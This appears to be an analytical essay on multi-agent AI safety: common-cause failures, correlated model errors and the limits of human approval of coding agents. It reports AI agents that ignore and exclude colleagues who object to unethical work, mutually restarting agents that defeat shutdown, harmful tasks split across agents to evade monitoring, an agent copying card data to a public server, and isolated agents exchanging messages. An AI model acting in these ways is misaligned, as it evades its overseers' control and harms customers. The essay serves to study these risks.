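Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found that agents with a broad role often raised ethical concerns, but those with a narrow job, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, just did the job. They ignored emails from the agents who objected, then left those agents off later emails, so the final proposal could go ahead as if nobody had objected. In other cases, agents added a caveat to an unethical idea instead of rejecting it, apparently because their training made them helpful to whoever was asking.

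One of the news teams made a mistake that resembles the double tax. One agent wrote a description of the software that included the goal of reducing misinformation. Another agent wrote the code that ranked the articles, using this formula:

priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

The code put the articles with the highest priority first. At 80% confidence, a story with a misinformation score of 0.9 got a priority of 0.87, while one with a score of 0.1 got only 0.31. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were false. A single agent on the same task multiplied each article's expected popularity by a penalty for misinformation, and 20% of its recommendations were false. The organisation's list got more views, 4.1 million against the single agent's 2.7 million. Neither of the organisation's two agents could see the other's work. The formula may also have been a simple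 mistake.

In the transcripts, review by other agents often failed to catch such things. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the ticket without comparing it with their own work. In one case, an agent had written a fairly balanced way of ranking articles, then approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation. Shen and colleagues suspect that having a reviewer makes each agent assume that ethics is someone else's job. If so, the billing team's engineer and approver could make the same assumption about each other. The transcripts are evidence that simple review didn't close the gap, but they can't show how large the gap would have been without it.

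The researchers also sampled 90 consultancies with different sizes, roles and lines of communication. These features made little difference to ethics, whereas instructing more of the agents to ignore ethics made the proposals clearly worse. The choice of model mattered a great deal too. The table shows how far the organisations fell below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1, with Opus 4.1 and with Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety when it works as an agent:

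| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and organisations more ethical by the same amount, so the gap between them did not change. On the other tasks, the gap almost disappeared.

Shen and colleagues tried three more models. Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in an organisation, so there was little room for a gap. GPT-5-Mini showed no gap in ethics either, but its organisations did much worse at business than its single agents because they often failed to send emails in the right format.

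The experiment shows that testing a single agent isn't enough. A company that tested Opus 4.1 alone on the lending task would have seen it refuse, and might have expected its organisation to refuse as well. The experiment also shows that the pattern can arise without human greed or fear of a boss, since dividing up the work and losing the objections along the way was enough to produce it. It doesn't establish that groups of AI agents always behave worse than single ones.

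### Whether alignment composes

Großmann concludes from this experiment and others like it: "Alignment does not compose." Checking that each agent is aligned doesn't establish that the group is aligned. The same problem arises when the group deals with people, institutions and other groups, so he thinks alignment has to be established again at each level.

He also cautions that the studies he cites define alignment in different ways, and that none of them shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. In one study, an agent counts as aligned if it follows its own default opinion, and pressure to conform can drive a whole population to the opposite opinion. The population clearly fails by that standard, but the standard has little to do with ethics.

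The caveat matters for Shen and colleagues' experiment, where single Opus 4.1 agents averaged 5.75 out of 7 for ethics when they agreed to write a proposal. That score is good but leaves room for faults. Perhaps each agent had a weakness that rarely showed while it could see the whole problem, and the organisation gave it a narrow job that brought the weakness out. If so, better agents might solve the problem. This explanation fits the results for Opus 4.5 on the consultancy and sepsis tasks, but the news task is harder to explain this way.

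The general claim doesn't depend on these experiments, because the double tax already proves that parts which meet their specifications can form a whole that doesn't meet its own. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also cites a result that agents who are individually corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct them or shut them down, can be incorrigible as a group. Suppose two programs each stop when someone tells them to, but each also restarts the other if it stops. An operator who stops them one at a time will never have both switched off.

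Someone can also combine safe parts into an unsafe whole on purpose. Anderson warns that a person can divide a harmful task into harmless-looking steps and give each to a different agent, so that monitoring the agents individually reveals nothing wrong. In the billing company, someone could file a ticket requesting a record of every failed payment, including the card number, to help with repairs. They could later file another asking the team to share its repair records with an outside support firm. An engineer who saw only one of these tickets might reasonably carry it out, but carrying out both would send customers' card details outside the company.

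Großmann is right that the analyst has to check the whole system, but that check doesn't have to start from nothing each time. If the analyst knows what each part guarantees and assumes, she can concentrate on the assumptions that another part, or someone outside the team, could break. For the two tickets, that means checking who will be able to read the record of failed payments, and checking again whenever that access changes.

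## Overlapping systems and shared parts

Systems overlap when they share a component. The coding assistant and the repository, for example, belong to both the billing team and the website team. The analyst could map every part of the billing team and still miss a hazard that starts with someone outside it.

Trim explains overlap with two carpenters on a worksite, brothers who share one saw and run a family business. Each brother knows how to use the saw but can't cut wood without it, so Trim counts it as part of both brothers' systems. The business is another system, and Trim thinks it is probably the most useful one to consider if you want the wood to become fine furniture.

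Both brothers are inside the business, an arrangement called nesting. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in a delivery company. The company wants cheap and punctual deliveries, and each driver has the smaller goal of completing one route on time. The company can meet its goal only if the drivers' goals fit with it. A failure in the inner system is automatically a problem for the outer one. For example, the company loses parcels when a driver crashes.

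The brothers' two systems share only the saw, and neither system is nested in the other. If one brother breaks his arm, the other can still cut wood, but if either breaks the saw, neither can. The billing and website teams overlap in the same way, and both are nested in the company.

One person can also have several roles. Trim treats "carpenter" as a role that runs on a person, much as a program runs on a computer. Each brother is also an owner of the business and a member of the family, and takes what he knows and feels from one role into the others, so a quarrel at home may determine who gets the saw on Monday. An engineer who splits her week between the two software teams can warn one about a fault she found in the other, but she can also spread a bad habit between them. Chin and colleagues point out that someone can even be part of the system she uses to reach her own goals, such as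 a teacher who sets the aims for a class and then teaches it.

### Counting the saw twice

Suppose the saw can cut 40 boards a day. An analyst who studied either brother alone would correctly conclude that he can cut 40 boards a day. If she added the two figures, she would conclude that the business can cut 80, but it can cut only 40 because only one brother can use the saw at a time. The mistake does no harm if each brother needs ten boards, because they can take turns. It matters when they need more than 40 between them.

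Safety plans can contain the same mistake. Suppose each software team plans to deal with a bad release by calling the company's one on-call engineer, who can restore the previous version in an hour. Each plan works by itself, but if both teams release a bad version on the same evening, one has to wait two hours, and customers may pay wrong amounts during the second hour. A fault in the shared assistant could cause both bad releases, so the timing may not be a coincidence.

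### How many systems there are

An analyst who tries to list all the overlapping systems will find them hard to count. Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the problem of the many, which Peter Unger described in 1980. A cloud has no sharp edge, so many droplets might or might not be part of it. Each choice of which to include gives a slightly different collection of droplets, and each collection seems to qualify as the cloud equally well. So there seem to be either millions of clouds or none, where people would ordinarily count one.

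It is also unclear whether some people and tools belong to the billing team. A contractor helps one day a month, a website engineer occasionally edits billing files, and one of the engineers keeps notes in a private spreadsheet. The contractor, the website engineer and the spreadsheet could each be in or out, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 candidates for the billing team. Chin and colleagues mention that larger groups have unclear boundaries too. The field of mathematics surely includes a professor of mathematics, but it is less clear whether it includes a retired one.

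David Lewis suggested that the candidates overlap so much that they are almost identical, and that we ordinarily count almost identical things as one. Another reply is that "cloud" is vague. However someone makes the word precise, exactly one collection of droplets will qualify, so it is true that there is one cloud. Under either reply, the analyst can say that there is one billing team. The website team still counts as a separate team, because the two share a couple of tools but have different people, tickets and code.

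Nearly identical candidates can still have different hazards. The candidate with the spreadsheet and the one without it differ by a single file, but if the engineer has been copying card numbers into that file, only the candidate with the spreadsheet contains the most serious hazard. The analyst can count the two candidates as one team and still examine each doubtful part separately.

Scott Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) formalizes how one world can be divided up in several ways. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for an agent, a set of possibilities for its environment, and a rule that gives the resulting world for each combination. It can be written as a matrix, with a row for each option and a column for each possibility. If the elder brother is the agent, the environment includes his brother, and the entry where both reach for the saw is a world in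 which they argue and nobody cuts.

| Elder brother's options | Younger brother reaches for the saw | Younger brother leaves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach for the saw | Nobody cuts | Elder cuts |
| Leave it | Younger cuts | Nobody cuts |

An agent can ensure a result if some row gives that result in every column. The elder brother can't ensure that he cuts any wood, since that depends on the younger. He can ensure that his brother doesn't cut any, by reaching for the saw. Swapping the rows and columns makes the younger brother the agent, with the same limits.

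A third frame treats the business as the agent. Its rows are the four combinations of the brothers' choices, and it needs only one column if nothing else affects the saw. The business can ensure that the elder cuts, or that the younger does, by choosing the right row. No frame has both brothers cutting at once, so someone working from the matrices wouldn't arrive at 80 boards.

An analyst can also use the frames to find the assumptions behind a claim about capability. "The elder brother can cut wood" is true as long as the younger leaves the saw alone. Similarly, the billing team can restore its software in an hour if the website team doesn't need the on-call engineer. The analyst can put the website team's needs in the columns and check whether the claim holds in every column.

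Garrabrant's definition doesn't determine which frames are worth using. It allows, for example, a frame whose agent is the saw together with the elder brother's left hand. The adaptation test narrows the choice to systems that would change what they do if their actions had different effects, such as the brothers and the business.

### Competition and influence

Sharing has advantages. The company has only one assistant to check, and an engineer who corrects a price in the repository corrects it for both teams. But a shared part can create hazards in four ways. The systems may compete for it, its failure may affect all of them at once, one system may influence another through it, or the systems may give it conflicting instructions.

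Competition can affect a team that has changed nothing. Suppose the assistant's maker limits how many requests the company can send each day. The website team prepares for a big sale and uses up the limit by noon. The billing engineers still have tickets to close, so they skip the extra tests they usually ask the assistant to write. An analyst looking only at the billing team would see its testing get worse for no apparent reason. The company could prevent this by reserving part of the limit for each team, just as the brothers could agree on who has the saw in the mornings.

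One team can influence another even if their members never speak to each other. Suppose the website team saves an instruction in the repository to round prices up to the next whole pound, because whole pounds look tidier on the page. The assistant reads the instruction while drafting an invoice for the billing team and rounds up the charge as well. The instruction was correct for the website, and nobody on the website team touched the billing code.

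The teams were connected through a file that the assistant could read, so putting them in separate offices wouldn't have helped. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages on a shared board. The analyst can look for such routes by putting a harmless but distinctive instruction, such as an odd way of naming variables, in the website team's files and checking whether the billing team's drafts follow it. If they do, she can restrict which files the assistant reads for each team.

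### When both teams miss a defect

A common-cause failure is the failure of several systems or safeguards at once because of something they share. Suppose the billing team and the website team each release a new version every week, and each misses a serious defect in 2% of its releases. If only one team's version is wrong, customers soon notice that their bills don't match the website. If both are wrong in the same week, the bills and the website may show the same wrong price, so nobody complains.

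If the two teams' misses are unrelated, both teams miss a defect in 0.04% of weeks (0.02 × 0.02), or about once every 48 years.

Now suppose that the shared assistant causes 30% of each team's misses, and that whenever it misleads one team, it also misleads the other.

1. The assistant causes both teams to miss a defect in 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 of weeks.
2. Each team misses a defect for reasons of its own in 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 of weeks, so this happens to both by coincidence in 0.014 × 0.014 = 0.000196 of weeks.
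3. Together, these make 0.006196, or about 0.62%.

A joint miss now happens about once in three years. Reliability engineers call this calculation a beta-factor model, with the 30% as the beta factor. The risk of a joint miss is about 15 times as high as before, but each team still misses a defect in 2% of its releases, so the analyst can't detect the change from their separate error rates. She has to compare the teams' records week by week.

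Effort is better spent on reducing the misses that come from the assistant. Halving them would lower the joint figure from 0.62% to about 0.32%, while halving both teams' other misses would lower it only to 0.60%.

The assumption that the assistant always misleads both teams is pessimistic, since the teams give it different tickets. If only half of the misses it causes affected both teams, and the rest fell on one team or the other by chance, the joint figure would be about 0.33%, still eight times the figure for unrelated misses.

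### Whether a second model would help

The company could give the website team an assistant from a different maker. This would help only to the extent that the two assistants make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models, the kind of AI program behind most coding assistants, make the same mistakes. They tested more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company were more likely to make the same mistakes, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder for a buyer to find two good assistants that fail differently.

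The 60% can't replace the 30% in the calculation for the two teams, because it doesn't show how often both models are wrong. Some of the agreement may also arise because models in general are especially likely to give certain wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this with a measure that combines how often two models are both wrong with how often they then give the same answer. It compares the result with a baseline based on how likely other models are to give each question's wrong answers. The correction helps to explain why two models agree. It makes less difference to the billing company's customers, who are overcharged whether the two assistants share a peculiarity or have both made a mistake that every model is prone to.

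Coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers download by name from a public registry, so an attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it for somebody to install. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models from four companies on about 40,000 programming questions each. All five models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of every model in the test.

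Most invented names are probably less widespread. In the earlier experiment that Churilov repeated, on models from 2023 and 2024, 81% of the invented names each came from only one model. A second assistant would therefore protect the company against many of the first one's inventions, but not against those 104. Attackers seem slow to exploit invented names, since people had registered only about 1% of the new ones within six months.

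How much models share mistakes also seems to depend on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If the same holds for checking code, replacing two human checkers with two equally accurate models could make it more likely that both miss the same error.

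But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors across 62 tasks. The errors of several weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. Claude and Gemini were the two best models in that test, so this is the reverse of Kim and colleagues' finding that better models have more errors in common. The billing company therefore can't rely on a general figure. It would have to give both assistants old tickets with known pitfalls and count how often both make the same mistake.

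Comparing models in pairs isn't enough if the company wants three or more of them to check each other. Suppose each of three checkers is wrong half the time, and the first two make errors independently. If the third is wrong exactly when only one of the first two is wrong, the three are never all wrong together. If the third is instead wrong exactly when the first two are both wrong or both right, all three are wrong together a quarter of the time. In both cases, any two checkers' errors are statistically independent, so the pairwise correlations are zero.

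Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this limit in general and measures its effect on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models were wrong on the same 5.2% of a set of 330 mathematics problems, while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is uncertain because it comes from only 17 problems, and a few of those may have incorrect official answers. All the models also failed on the same 7.9% of coding problems, which Chen graded by running the code. Voting or choosing among the models' answers can't help with these problems, because none of the answers is right.

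### One vendor and 156 employers

A shared part can connect organisations that have never dealt with each other. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screened job applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and an algorithm decided from their play whether to recommend them for each job. Employers usually rejected anyone it didn't recommend.

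Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4% got no recommendation for any of them, more than would be expected by chance. Applicants would have to apply for 25 jobs to bring that figure below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues found no such pattern in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. Assuming independent decisions there predicted very accurately how many people were rejected everywhere they applied.

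pymetrics trained an algorithm for each client, although 42 of the algorithms screened applicants for more than one company. It also stored each applicant's game results and reused them if she applied for another job within 330 days. Poor results could therefore count against her even at an employer with a different algorithm. An auditor who compared only the algorithms would miss the shared record, just as an analyst who tested only the coding assistant would miss the repository.

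In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question whether using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk that some people are shut out of every opportunity. Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market gives some support to both sides. When each of 20 firms chose a language model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75 to the power of 20, or 0.3%. If all the firms had used one model, it would have been 75%, because every firm would have picked the same quarter.

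In a second simulation, which measured hiring rather than interviews, each firm had one vacancy and each applicant could accept one offer. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because the highest-ranked applicants had several offers to choose from. But the firms were less likely to hire the best applicants.

Limited vacancies soften the effect of sharing in a job market, because a job that one applicant doesn't get is open to another. The billing company has no such offset, because if the assistant misleads both teams, one customer's overpayment doesn't make another customer's bill more accurate.

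### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Each crew belonged to two systems meant to prevent collisions. One was air traffic control, where a controller in Zurich kept aircraft apart by giving instructions over the radio. The other was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), made up of a device in each aircraft. When two aircraft get dangerously close, their devices coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

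The official German report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructs the last minute. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet.

1. At 21:34:49 (UTC), 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend.
2. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend.
3. The Russian copilot pointed out that the device was telling them to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.
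4. The controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instructions, repeated his own. The Russian crew kept descending, and so did the cargo crew, who were following their device.
5. At 21:35:32 the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

The two aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either system could have kept them apart. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If both had followed only the controller, the cargo plane would have stayed at 36,000 feet and probably passed about 1,100 feet above the other.

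Both crews were following their training. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the Russian airline had taught its crews to put the controller's instructions before the device's, and the cargo airline had taught the opposite. The device's manual described it as a backup to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller had priority. A near-collision in Japan in January 2001 had already shown the danger of conflicting instructions. A controller mixed up two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Just after it began descending, its device told the crew to climb, but they kept following the controller. The other aircraft was descending on its own device's instructions, and the two avoided a collision only by manoeuvring at the last moment.

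The BFU recommended that international rules give TCAS priority over controllers. A rule giving controllers priority would have been just as clear, but it might not have prevented this collision. The controller never told the cargo crew to stay level, so they might have followed TCAS anyway. TCAS also had information about its instructions to both aircraft, whereas the controller knew only what he had told one of them to do.

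Other shared parts had failed that night. The controller was covering two workstations ten feet apart while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. A late arrival at another airport kept taking him away from the screen that showed the two aircraft. Planned maintenance had disabled a visual collision warning and the main telephone line, and the backup line didn't work. A controller in Germany saw the danger on his screen and tried three times to call Zurich, but couldn't get through.

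Like the Russian crew, the on-call engineer could receive conflicting instructions, in his case from the two software teams. Suppose Wednesday's release fixes a leak of card details on the website but brings back the double discount. The approver tells him to restore Monday's version so that customers pay the right amount, while the website team tells him to keep Wednesday's to prevent the leak. Each instruction is right for the team that gives it, but obeying either one alone causes a loss. He could keep Wednesday's version live and pause all card charges until somebody fixes the discount, but he is much more likely to think of this if the two teams have agreed on it in advance.

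## What a human in the loop contributes

The billing company relies on its approver to catch errors that the engineers and the tests miss. How many she catches depends on when she looks and whether her mistakes differ from the coding assistant's.

### Approving, supervising and reviewing

A person can check a machine's work before it takes effect, while it is happening, or afterwards. When the person is an approver, nothing takes effect until she says yes. A supervisor watches the machine work and can step in, but the work goes ahead if she does nothing. A reviewer looks at the results afterwards. Only the approver is a human in the loop in the strict sense, because only her decision is required.

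If an approver goes home early, the release waits until morning, but a supervised machine keeps running after its supervisor leaves. Reviewing afterwards is good enough for harm the company can undo, such as an overcharge it can refund the next day. It's no use for leaked card details, because the leak can't be undone.

The billing engineers also give approvals during the week. Many coding assistants are now agents that can run commands and open files as well as draft code, and they often ask permission first. Suppose the assistant is repairing an invoice and asks to copy the customer table, which includes card details, to a test server that outsiders can read. The engineer agrees. The invoice code works correctly, so the approver releases it. She sees only changes, tickets and test results, none of which show that the card details have already left the company.

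Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about these two kinds of check. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without looking closely more often than those who didn't. Knowing about incidents may not make people careful, or careless approval may lead to more incidents for them to know about.

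People can also set limits in advance, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found through interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. A rule such as "never copy customer data" works even when no one is supervising the agent. But the paper also describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The rules people wrote blocked less overreach than asking them about each action or having an AI model review the actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

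With practice, users seem to move from approving to supervising. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users of that coding agent let it work for long periods without approving each step, but interrupt it more often. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, but reviews each step when the work affects other teams. That seems sensible, since he probably knows less about what could go wrong for them.

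### What a human check needs

A check can fail even though a conscientious person is doing it. She needs at least five things, and the billing team's approver could lack any of them:

| What the check needs | How the approver could lack it |
| --- | --- |
| Information | She sees the changed code but not the prices customers agreed to |
| Time | She has two hours for 40 changes, which is three minutes each |
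| Competence | She used to write pricing code but hasn't for five years |
| Authority | Her manager can release a version that she has sent back |
| Errors unlike the machine's | She relies on tests that contain the assistant's own wrong guess |

A human in the loop can fail to prevent an accident if they lack any one of information, competence, time or authority. Before the mid-air collision over Überlingen, the Russian copilot had the information and the competence, and he spoke up in time, but the instructor in command overruled him.

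Filling one gap can also widen another. If the company sends the approver every command the assistant ran that week, she has more information but less time to read each item. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who oversee AI agents are normally in this position. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them, and the person overseeing it is usually trying to do her own work at the same time.

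### How closely people look

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The rate alone doesn't prove this, because a perfect checker would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which is more telling because it shows that they do push back on some things. Even so, we can't tell how carefully users check permission requests without knowing which requests were dangerous.

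Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which it did know. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and gave them a practice project. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing.) The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. An automated check, itself an AI model, judged the same commands. Anthropic's published counts are enough to work out all four combinations:

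| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automated check caught 89%. Of the 116 commands that got past the automated check, the testers caught 6. Adding a human to the automated check would have reduced the misses from 11.0% to 10.4%. At their overall rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116, so the commands the automated check missed were probably harder for people as well.

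Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it was about to replace most permission requests with the automated check. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and an engineer protecting her own customers' card details might do much better. But indifference alone does not easily explain why the testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

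### Two imperfect checks

Two mediocre checks can make a good one if they miss different things. Suppose that a version of the billing software contains 100 hazards. The approver working alone would find 80 of them, and an AI tool would find 70. How many they both miss depends on how their errors are related:

1. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6 hazards.
2. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.06 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.152, or about 15 hazards.
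3. If the approver reads the tool's list first, and as a result finds only 60% of what the tool missed, both miss 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 12 hazards.

The approver alone would miss 20, so the tool helps in every case. It saves her 14 hazards in the first case and only about 5 in the second, although neither of them has become any worse at the job. (This is the same effect as a common-cause failure between two teams.)

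*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses the first calculation to criticise a safety test for AI models in laboratories. The researchers behind the test had concluded that current models were unsafe to use there because none scored above 70% on identifying hazards. Radpour replies that a laboratory already has people in it, and that they and the model tend to fail for different reasons. People get tired and stop noticing familiar dangers, while a model's performance doesn't depend on the time of day. In one of Radpour's examples, a researcher on a night shift finds only half the hazards, and adding a tool that finds 70% reduces the share missed from 50% to 15%.

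The calculation assumes that somebody deals with every hazard that either the approver or the tool finds. This is reasonable for lists, since the approver can add the tool's list to her own and accept some false alarms. It is less reasonable for decisions, because if the tool recommends a release and the approver wants to hold it back, somebody has to choose between them. The company could hold back every version that either one objects to, but then it would sometimes delay a repair that customers need.

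Radpour also accepts that the errors can become correlated, and says the most dangerous case is when people defer uncritically to a wrong answer. But the numbers don't include that case.

### What the tool's list does to the search

Deference is the starting point of Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper about engineers who use AI to look for hazards. In the arrangement that Siddique considers standard, the AI writes the first analysis and an engineer reviews it. Four things then reduce what she finds for herself, and Siddique gives each an illustrative value:

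1. The AI's list frames what counts as a hazard, so she considers only 80% of the possibilities.
2. She spends most of her effort checking the list, and 30% of it looking for anything else.
3. When she finds a hazard the AI didn't list, she doubts herself, and keeps only 70% of these findings.
4. Managers see how fast the AI works and cut her time to 60%.

The product of these factors leaves her with about 10% of her ability. An engineer who would find 85% of hazards alone now finds 8.6% of those the AI missed. If the AI finds 65% of hazards, the two together find 68% (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086), which is worse than the 85% the engineer would have found without the tool.

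Changing the order reverses the result. If the engineer finishes her own analysis before the AI looks for gaps in it, Siddique's formula gives 90%. If three engineers and the AI all work separately and combine their lists afterwards, it gives 88%. The two-point difference isn't meaningful, because Siddique includes a 12% allowance for shared blind spots in the second case but not in the first.

Radpour and Siddique use almost the same arithmetic but reach opposite conclusions, because they make different assumptions about how much of a person's own ability survives once she has seen the machine's answer. In Radpour's figures, she keeps all of it, while in Siddique's she keeps a tenth. With Siddique's other numbers, the AI-first arrangement beats the engineer alone only if she keeps more than about two-thirds of her ability. Siddique didn't measure any of the four values and asks other researchers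 to do so.

### Evidence from human-AI teams

Psychologists described automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine, long before language models. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Participants with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Overall, they did worse at monitoring than participants without the aid.

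It also affects experienced professionals. Siddique cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work that the AI was bad at. Knowing that a machine did the work may not protect people much either. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but didn't review it any more thoroughly overall.

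*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. The AI systems in those experiments are now old, so the averages may not hold for current ones.

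This meta-analysis supports adding AI to human work, which is what Radpour cites it for, but it gives much less support to adding a human to AI work, because that requires a different comparison. Comparing the pair with the approver alone helps a company decide whether to buy the approver a tool, but deciding whether it still needs the approver requires comparing the pair with the tool alone. Radpour also cites medical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, but that too is a comparison with unaided clinicians.

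A more recent experiment by Shi and colleagues helps put a rough number on the disagreement between Radpour and Siddique. People who saw the model's three best answers kept about 56% of their ability to correct its mistakes (20.6% against 36.7%). A second kind of help, in which a different model split the task into parts and gave people the ones it was unsure of, was associated with a drop from 36.2% to 21.8%, which means people kept about 60%. If the engineer in Siddique's example kept 56%, the AI-first arrangement would find about 82% of hazards, compared with 85% for the engineer alone, a much smaller loss than the fall to 68%. The estimate is rough because Shi and colleagues asked people to judge answers, not search for hazards, and their comparison was observational.

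In the same data, the groups' errors were far from independent of the model's. Unaided groups were wrong on 37.5% of the questions and the model on 34.7%. Both were wrong on 22.0%, compared with the 13.0% expected if their errors had been independent. When the groups could see the model's three answers, they shared its errors on about 27.6% of the questions.

Help moved people towards the model's answer whether or not it was right. On questions the model had got right, the two kinds of help were associated with accuracy gains of 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points, which offset losses elsewhere, so total accuracy barely changed. But an approver's job is to catch the bad cases, and on unsafe plans accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first kind of help and to 84.9% with the second. Showing people the right answer was not enough either. In a set of questions about deception, the answer the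 model ranked first was sometimes wrong while another on its list was right. In those cases, only 11% of the people who chose from the list picked the right answer, even though nothing told them which one the model had ranked first.

Even so, a person can be a better partner for a model than another model is. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of the two AI models. But less correlated errors help only if the person is also looking for problems. In Anthropic's experiment, the correlation between the testers' misses and the automated check's was only about 0.09, yet the testers added almost nothing because they caught so little.

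Both problems suggest that the approver should commit to her own answers first. She could write down what a dozen sample customers should pay before she sees the assistant's code or test results, and then compare her figures with the assistant's. This is Siddique's best arrangement, and Shi and colleagues also propose testing it. It takes longer than reading a finished draft, so it makes most sense for changes to prices.

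### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of why monitoring a machine is hard. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable at it, but they still leave people to watch the machine and take over when it meets something the designers couldn't automate. People lose skills they don't use, and they get less practice as the machine improves, so they are out of practice when they have to take over in the hardest cases.

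In the billing team, the approver can judge pricing code today because she spent years writing it. If the assistant now writes it all, her knowledge will gradually go out of date, and her successor may never have had any. No week's release will look riskier than the last. This loss is slower than the one in Anthropic's experiment, where the testers' attention faded within a session. It is also harder to reverse, since a break might restore attention but wouldn't make up for five years without practice.

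Mitchell and colleagues argue that the irony applies to AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer." They cite studies that link long use of AI to weaker critical thinking and lost skills. Evidence about coding agents is still preliminary. Salerno and colleagues mention one study in which students using agents initially did better on their tasks but understood the code less well.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the decline could reinforce itself. Developers may treat users' approvals as evidence that an agent did well, and train the next version on them. But a tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly, so training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which are less tiring to read but also less informative. This could happen without anyone intending it, but it is still a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues don't measure it.

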